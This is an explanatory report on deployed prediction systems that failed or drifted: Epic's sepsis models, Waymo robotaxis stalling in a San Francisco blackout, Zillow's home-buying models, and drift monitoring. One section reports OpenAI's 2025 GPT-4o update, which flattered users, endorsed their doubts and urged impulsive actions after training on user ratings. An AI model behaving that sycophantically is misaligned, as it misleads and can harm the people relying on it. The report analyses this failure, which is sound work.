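The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts surged in 2020, is the best-known case of a model that did worse when tested independently. Epic Systems, the records-software company that developed it, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study of close to 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, which found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

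The two figures came from different methods as well as different hospitals. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies apply, and they excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

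Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have made the model miss more sepsis cases, and it already missed two-thirds of them. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

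Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 hospitalisations with sepsis. The researchers reported the same percentage as a weakness, apparently describing the same patients. To find them, staff would have had to check about 7,000 hospitalisations with alerts, or nearly 40 for each patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much an early warning helps.

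Later work at Michigan suggested that the model relied on a cue like the repeated blood test. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model looked accurate in data on 77,000 adults partly because it made many of its predictions after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.62 overall and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for predictions made before treatment. How early such a cue appears depends on how quickly a hospital's doctors act, and once they have acted, they need the warning less.

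Comparing hospitals within one network removes some of the differences in method. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from Michigan Medicine, reports on nine networked hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

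*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined these nine hospitals with two other studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The interval is for the average, so an individual hospital's AUROC can fall well outside it. The review also estimates that 99.7% of the variation between results is not due to chance. With over 900,000 cases, chance variation is so small that even modest differences would give a figure close to 100%.

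### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

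| Site | Median stay | AUROC | Threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 22 hours | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 30 hours | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 5 hours | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 5 hours | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so this time the independent results were about as good as the company's own. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

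These results may reflect a feedback loop. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both, so it could help create the case that confirms it. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates after the launch matched earlier rates, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. But all four sites had already used the old version's alerts, so the earlier rates could have included some of this effect.

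The AUROC may differ between sites mainly because their patients differ. It is higher when more of the patients without the condition are easy to rule out. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above a seriously ill patient without sepsis 75% of the time, and above a patient with a minor problem, such as a sprained ankle, 98% of the time. If minor cases make up 90% of the patients without sepsis, the AUROC is 0.96. If they make up 20%, it is 0.80, even though the 75% and 98% rates are unchanged.

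Results from Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals, show this effect. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version there silently, after local training, on 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, the median stay of five hours suggests a similarly large share of short visits. Comparing two models at one site is therefore more informative than comparing one model across two sites.

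Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and the same scores, and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range of 0.09 is nearly as wide as the gap between the Michigan and MetroHealth sites.

Similar differences exist within a single hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Different patient numbers could explain some of that gap, since weak links are easier to detect in a larger group. Scores based on fixed rules were less accurate where their variables had weaker links to sepsis, while the accuracy of machine-learning models varied less.

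### Counting patients or counting predictions

The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a day gets almost 100 scores. Researchers can measure the model's accuracy per patient or per prediction, and the results differ greatly.

Suppose 5 of 100 patients develop sepsis. A model that runs hourly raises alerts for 4 of them in each of the four hours before onset. It also raises alerts for 20 patients without sepsis, in 20 different hours each. Its precision is 17% per patient (4 of the 24 patients with alerts develop sepsis) but 4% per prediction (16 of the 416 alerts are correct).

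Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a gap of about this size in real data. The second Epic version, without local training, ran silently at three hospitals near Boston during 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | False alerts per correct alert |
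|---|---|---|---|
| One result per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Every prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

For patients with sepsis, the patient-level method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excludes any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUROC doesn't match any decision a clinician faces.

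Prediction-level scores also depend on how far ahead researchers look and how they combine the hours. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so a model can't raise its score just by predicting higher risk early in a stay, when sepsis is more common. Dutta and colleagues, who also looked eight hours ahead, reported a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84. Their model was trained locally, but the methods and patients also differed, so the gap between the two studies' scores can't be attributed to local training alone.

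The patient-level figure is a fair guide if only the first alert creates work, for example by putting the patient on a watch list, but the number of alerts is more useful if every alert interrupts a nurse. With the old version, staff at Michigan would have had to check 8 patients to find one with sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives a figure of 109 if they responded to every alert and wanted to find sepsis that would develop within four hours.

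Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though precision stayed low. In the Boston data, the same muting period lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts in patients who went on to develop sepsis. A muting rule can therefore make a model less useful even when neither the model nor the patients have changed.

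### Sites that produce data at different rates

The longer patients stay, the more chances the model has to raise a false alarm. The median patient had 93 predictions at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each prediction had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 37% of patients with 93 predictions would have at least one, compared with 5% of those with 11. Successive scores for one patient are usually similar, so the real difference is smaller, but a threshold that suits one site can still produce too many false alarms at another.

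Sites also differ in how quickly test results arrive. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's scores in the first hour if a complete blood count isn't available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% in Oregon and 10% at Emory.

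The model gave no usable warning for any of these patients. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% at every site to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. A hospital might gain more by speeding up its laboratory than by improving the model.

Small sites also produce too few cases to check a model. Two of the hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues were critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. In five and a half months they had 102 sepsis cases between them, while the two academic centres had 3,354. If a model catches 60% of cases, an estimate of that rate from 102 cases has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

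Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 370 cases. The academic centres together collect that many in less than three weeks, but one critical access hospital would need more than three years. By then the patients, the tests or the software may have changed, so the result would average over different conditions. Pooling results from similar small hospitals is faster, but it can hide a failure at one of them.

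### Models that kept working elsewhere

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model designed for use at hospitals where it wasn't trained. The first part of the model turns a patient's measurements and their timing into a compact summary that depends less on which values are missing. The second part compares this summary with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the summary isn't similar enough to either group, the system marks the case as indeterminate and gives no risk score. Otherwise, a third part calculates the risk.

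The researchers trained COMPOSER at one academic hospital and tested it on records from another. Its AUROC there was 0.925 in intensive care and 0.938 in the emergency department, compared with 0.910 in both for an ordinary neural network. False alarms per patient-hour fell by 85% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department, but precision in intensive care rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. These results are hard to reconcile unless many correct alarms disappeared too, or the two measures count alarms differently.

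A system could also avoid false alarms by making no prediction for difficult patients, so it matters which cases it leaves out. Across more than six million predictions, COMPOSER marked as indeterminate about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. In a typical group of patients, only about 1% of those with sepsis had no usable prediction in the period before onset. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate case. Their suggestions include ordering more tests when too much data is missing.

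The comparison with Epic's old version is less favourable to COMPOSER than it first appears. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the false-alarm rates were almost the same, and Epic's alerts were more precise, at 35.9% compared with 20.8%. The comparison also took place at the hospital where COMPOSER was trained. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 at that hospital, compared with 0.63 at Michigan, which again shows how much measured performance depends on the patients and the scoring method.

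COMPOSER's test used old records, but a delirium model has since worked in live use at a second hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The developers trained the model at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, partly on clinical notes, and ran it without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, where patients were older and differed in their diagnoses and rates of dementia. The AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second. Precision was higher at the second (25.9% compared with 19.4%), as can happen where a condition is more common.

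After the model was launched at Morningside, the average monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. The later patients were younger, so age is unlikely to explain the rise. Staff may have found cases that they used to miss, which was the purpose of the model. They may also have examined flagged patients more closely and recorded milder cases, which would make the alerts look more accurate. The two hospitals belong to one health system, so the result is weaker evidence about hospitals in other systems, where staff may write their notes differently.

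### Sharing, recalibrating or retraining

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can use it unchanged, adjust its output or retrain it. Using one shared model unchanged is the cheapest option, and results from every site add to the evidence about that model. But a shared alert threshold can fail even if the model ranks patients well. At the four health systems, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. Local tuning may have changed the scale of the scores, so the range might be narrower if every site used the same model unchanged.

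Recalibration keeps the model and converts its scores into local risks. A common method fits two numbers, c and d, to local outcomes:

new log-odds = c + d × old log-odds

This corrects for a different rate of disease. Sepsis occurred in 7.1% of encounters in Oregon and 2.2% at MetroHealth. If patients with and without sepsis otherwise look the same at both sites, a risk of 20% in Oregon corresponds to about 7% at MetroHealth. Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so a few hundred cases may be enough. If d is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't improve the AUROC.

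In the blood-test example, recalibration at hospital B fully repairs the version with weights of 15 and 15 by changing its 17% predictions to 2% and leaving its 32% predictions unchanged. It can't help the version that relies only on the repeated test, because every patient there has the same score. Retraining at hospital B would fix both versions, because the repeated test no longer distinguishes between patients there and the model would have to use blood pressure. Retraining at the original hospital would fix neither, and retraining at any site can make a model rely on a new pattern specific to that site.

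Retraining also needs far more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters from five months, a number that one of its critical access hospitals would take around 20 years to collect. Once each site has its own version of the model, a good result at one site is weaker evidence about the others.

The published results don't yet show how much local retraining adds. The new Epic version had a patient-level AUROC of 0.86 near Boston without local retraining, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems that had tuned it. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why their result matched Epic's own, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that it would have improved theirs. But the new version also differs from the old one in its design, so its better results can't be attributed to retraining alone. A hospital could measure the effect of retraining by running the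 shared, recalibrated and retrained versions silently on the same patients.

A group of hospitals can also train one model together. Mass General Brigham did this for all nine of its hospitals, and the AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the critical access hospitals. This gave the small hospitals a model they could not have trained alone. They would still need to choose their own threshold, since sepsis was less than a quarter as common at the small hospitals as at the academic centres.

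## Case reports of failures in service

Averages over many months or hospitals can hide a failure that lasts a few hours. A case report reconstructs one such event from logs, phone records and company statements, sometimes minute by minute. People write case reports only after something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how common such failures are. The company involved usually holds most of the data and decides what to release.

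### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic lanes or at junctions where the lights were out, and stayed there.

Waymo (2026) explained the stops in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

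The remote workers answer requests from the cars' software, which can accept or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, two months after the blackout, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. When city supervisors asked in March for the ratio of remote workers to cars, Waymo declined to give it, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

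The table combines times from the company's filing with times from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed two weeks later on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
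| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
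| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, by the regulator's definition, the car could not end without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining 63 or so, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. SFCTA's summary of the March hearing gives "over 1500" as the number of stalled robotaxis, but that figure is close to the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

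Waymo warned against reading the 1,593 stops as failures at dark signals. Some of the cars were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and others had stopped because of erratic driving by other people. Only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed about three-quarters of those signals without a long stop.

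The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after forty. Waymo has kept the lengths and locations of the stops confidential. In January it also refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the totals three weeks later.

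### What the city recorded

The city found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle. One of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At 5:32 pm, during the second fire, the city sent the operators of driverless cars a message to avoid the area. A dispatcher was still waiting for someone at Waymo to answer 21 minutes later.

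The dispatch log is strong evidence of the ambulance's delay, because it gives the place, the obstacle and the times. The rise from six incidents to 42 is weaker evidence about Waymo's cars in particular, since a blackout also creates traffic jams and gives people more reason to call. Calls to 911 rose by 43% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. However, SFMTA thinks the city undercounted the incidents, because its staff put urgent work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

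Within days of the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", in which the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The later filings mostly fit his view. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, the worst delays followed the rise in requests, and most of the stopped cars eventually drove on. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to its cars and to calls on the emergency hotline.

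Two earlier events fit this explanation less well. A Waymo car was in the firefighters' way at the substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge. The hotline had also failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

Operations are hard to separate completely from software, because the software determines when to request help and where the car waits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, makes this point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3.

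### Many requests with one cause

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a road crew, so their requests are scattered through the day. If a fleet sends an average of 900 independent requests an hour, the hourly count typically varies by about 30, or 3%, and an hour with 1,000 requests is very rare. In a blackout, every car in the area meets the same problem. If each car sends twice as many requests as usual, the total doubles to about 1,800, and it would also double in a larger fleet.

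This difference can make a rule that is safe for a small fleet unsafe for a large one. Suppose that requests keep one remote worker busy for every 100 cars. A standard rule for call centres adds a margin to this average workload, a, in proportion to its square root, for example

workers on duty = a + 2√a

The table shows the load ratio, ρ, on a normal day and during a blackout that doubles the number of requests. The figures are invented, since Waymo hasn't published its staffing rule.

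| Cars | Average workload | Workers on duty | Normal ρ | Blackout ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 900 | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 35 | 0.71 | 1.43 |

All three teams answer promptly on normal days. The largest team needs proportionally less spare capacity because fluctuations in independent requests average out, but this smaller reserve leaves it short when requests have a common cause. A manager who watched only normal days would see the service become more efficient as it grew.

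Waymo's explanation also involves scale. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was new. It wrote that this approach had worked during smaller outages but that it was now changing the approach to suit the current size of the fleet. On 20 December both the fleet and the outage were large, so how much each contributed can't be determined from the record. A large company can handle a blackout in one district by using staff who normally help cars elsewhere, but only while that district holds a small share of its cars.

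Signals were dark from noon, but requests did not surge until about 5 pm, and this delay remains partly unexplained. More signals may have failed during the afternoon, more cars may have been out by the evening, or nightfall may have made junctions harder to judge. The company has not published hourly counts of requests, cars and dark signals, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

Once answers were late, queues of cars could have made the delays worse. Suppose five cars are in line at a dark junction, each sends its request only when it reaches the front, and each answer takes three minutes. The fifth car then gets through after 15 minutes. If two lines block each other, the order of the answers also matters, because a car that has permission to go may still have no room to move. Smith suggested, explicitly as speculation, that poor sorting of the requests may have caused longer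 delays than the shortage of staff alone. Photographs of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis are consistent with this, but they can't show the order in which workers answered.

The late surge in reports, after Waymo had suspended service, may have a similar explanation. Cars returning to a depot after a suspension still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. People may also have reported cars that had been stopped there for some time.

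Of the three kinds of change, the change in arrival rate is the best documented. Waymo confirmed that requests rose far above normal and that answers slowed down, but nobody outside the company can calculate ρ without the numbers. Covariate shift is also clear, because dark signals are normally rare and became common. Concept drift in the narrow sense is possible but has to be inferred. The rule for a dark signal stayed the same, but other drivers may have stopped following it, which would have made the same gap in traffic less safe than usual.

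A feedback loop is also plausible. Waymo acknowledged that its waiting cars added to the congestion, and it listed congestion among the reasons its cars stopped. Stopped cars could therefore have caused more cars to stop, though nobody has measured how strong this effect was. The loop would have operated through traffic within hours, without any retraining.

This case shows that a fleet can be unsafe in a blackout even if each car can cross a dark junction. One case is not enough to estimate how likely another such failure is, or to tell how a different company's cars would have behaved.

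### Fixes and new rules

To limit the size of a surge, Waymo now lets its staff mark a region as blacked out. This gives every car there the same information and reduces the number of requests about dark signals, so one decision by a person can replace hundreds of nearly identical ones. However, a mistake in the marking would also affect every car in the region. To speed up the response, an automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, service was suspended 55 minutes after the surge began. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also given hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

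In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report cases in which a car becomes immobilised, and the department can limit the size of a fleet. The rules closely match the problems seen during the 20 December blackout, but the announcement doesn't mention the blackout and some of the rules carry out an earlier law, so it would be wrong to treat them all as a response to that event.

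In May, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had cited the blackout in objecting to the company's plans to expand. In August, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion and set the objection aside, on the grounds that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the safe operation of the cars on public roads.

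San Francisco had made a broader request, for emergency plans that each company would test with the city and update as its fleet grew. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, instead covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports. A separate state bill would set standards for remote operators and for technicians who help at the scene. It was awaiting a vote in August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026).

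Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, argued after the blackout that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Ed Markey, a US senator, then questioned seven companies about it. None of them disclosed how often remote workers step in, which is the figure outsiders need most (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A regulator that knows only the number of workers and cars can't tell whether 70 workers are plenty or barely enough.

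Waymo's cars stalled in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and that others blocked key streets. Several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the manual controls meant for emergency workers had reportedly not worked properly, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events.

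The July failure shows that one event can still affect many cars at once in a way that the company hasn't prepared for. If a traffic jam holds dozens of cars for hours, their batteries run low at about the same time, and the cars can't reach a charger until the jam clears. The failure didn't test the blackout fixes, because the traffic lights were working.

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), so it concerns how the cars drive. The same month, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a storm and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says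 Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*), which is closer to what Koopman had recommended. Pausing in advance works for hazards that can be forecast, but not for a substation fire, which comes without such warning.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

The second case involves users' reactions rather than a surge in requests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more flattering and agreeable. It also endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

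OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The company trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores for answers that training pushes the model to increase. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

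A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

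OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The trial could not easily have caught the problem. If users tend to prefer agreeable answers, a more flattering model will score better in a trial that measures what users like, just as it did in training.

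OpenAI documented one round of a feedback loop, in which people rated the answers of deployed models and those ratings helped train the next model. It is only an inference that the loop would grow stronger over several rounds, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The role of the ratings is also less certain than many retellings suggest, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Its explanation is an informed judgement by the people with the best access to the evidence.

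There is some evidence of drift in how people used the chatbot. OpenAI wrote that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That change could have made flattery more harmful without making the model more flattering. The company's account does not suggest that the arrival rate mattered. The older version was less flattering with the same users, which is good evidence that the update caused the change in behaviour, but not of which part was responsible.

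### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. It used computer models to estimate what each home would sell for some months later. On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes that summer for more than it now expected to sell them for.

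According to Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, in the company's announcement, the main reason was that home prices had proved much harder to forecast than expected, and a larger programme would have made earnings too volatile. The pandemic had frozen the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate, and the forecasts had been too high at some times and too low at others. This is good evidence of drift in the broad sense. However, Zillow did not publish the forecasts beside the eventual sale prices, so it is unclear whether the models had learned a relationship that later changed or had never been able to predict prices that far ahead.

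The company also reported a capacity problem. Two weeks before the closure, it had stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year because it had a backlog of homes to renovate and too few workers and supplies. From July to September it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. The ratio of purchases to sales, 3.2, overstates the load ratio because many homes bought in September could not have been ready for sale by the end of the month, however many workers the company had.

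The backlog would have made forecasting errors more expensive. Suppose a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month, but they stop rising on the day Zillow buys a home. If Zillow sells after three months, it gets less than it expected by 4.6% of the purchase price. If the backlog delays the sale to five months, the shortfall is 7.7%. Zillow also learns about the error two months later and may keep buying at the wrong prices in the meantime. Zillow reported both the forecasting errors and the backlog, but any estimate of how much of the loss came from their combination is an inference.

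Other explanations came later or from outside the company. One is that owners had information about their homes that the model lacked. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept 30% of the high offers and 10% of the low ones. Three-quarters of the homes it buys are then overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average, although its estimates are right on average. This selection must have affected Zillow to some extent. But it would have been present from the start, so it can't explain the timing of the loss unless the errors grew or the company began to bid more aggressively. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that it did bid more aggressively, by adding to the prices its models produced. An allegation in a lawsuit is weaker evidence than the company's own accounts, though a company also has reasons to blame an unpredictable market instead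 of its managers.

Zillow's purchases could have created a feedback loop in a few neighbourhoods where it bought many homes, by raising local prices from which its models then learned. Some people suspect this happened, but the company's announcements contain no evidence of it. A national effect is unlikely because the purchases in that quarter were well under 1% of US home sales.

Opendoor, a larger competitor, kept buying homes through the same months and did not close its programme, so the unusual market can't fully explain why Zillow closed its own. Zillow's decision also depended on how much risk it judged it could bear. A firm with the same forecasting errors but fewer unsold homes might have carried on.

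## How monitors detect drift, and how data volume affects them

Zillow could check a price forecast only when it sold the home, months after buying it. Signals that arrive before the outcome can give an earlier warning, but they are easier to misread.

### What a monitor can watch

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic papers and industry articles. It sorts what teams monitor into data, model behaviour, operations, and responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. True outcomes are often missing while a system is running, so teams use changes in the inputs and predictions as stand-ins for accuracy.

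These stand-ins can miss a lot. Suppose a company handles 10,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. Its model flags 16 of the fraudulent payments and 10 legitimate ones. Then every fraudster switches to small gift-card orders, which the model classifies as safe.

| What the monitor watches | Delay | Before | After | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and waiting times | Seconds | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nothing has changed |
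| Gift-card orders | Same day | 500 | 520 | Random variation, about 22 a day |
| Alerts | Same day | 26 | 10 | There is less fraud |
| Missed frauds | Weeks | 4 | 20 | Cardholders are reporting more of them |

Each signal is suited to different problems. Request counts, queue lengths and waiting times reveal overload within minutes, which is why Waymo added an alert for surges in requests. However, they don't show whether the system's answers are correct. Input checks are good at catching broken data feeds, such as a price field that switches from euros to cents. Output checks condense many inputs into one number, but the cause of a change can remain unclear, as it did with the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020.

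### How many labels it takes to notice a change

Even with labels, a monitor needs enough of them to distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. Suppose a model's long-run error rate is p₀ and it rises to p₁. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise needs about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

labelled cases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% (split between rises and falls) and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise from 10% to 12%, n is about 1,850.

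| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labelled cases needed | At 10,000 labels a day | At 500 a day | At 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7,250 | 17 hours | 15 days | 145 days |
| 12% | 1,850 | 4.4 hours | 3.7 days | 37 days |
| 20% | 86 | 12 minutes | 4 hours | 1.7 days |

Label delay, L, adds to these times. If labels take 30 days to arrive, the rise to 12% takes just over 30 days to detect at 10,000 labels a day and 67 days at 50 a day. More traffic can shorten only the part that depends on n.

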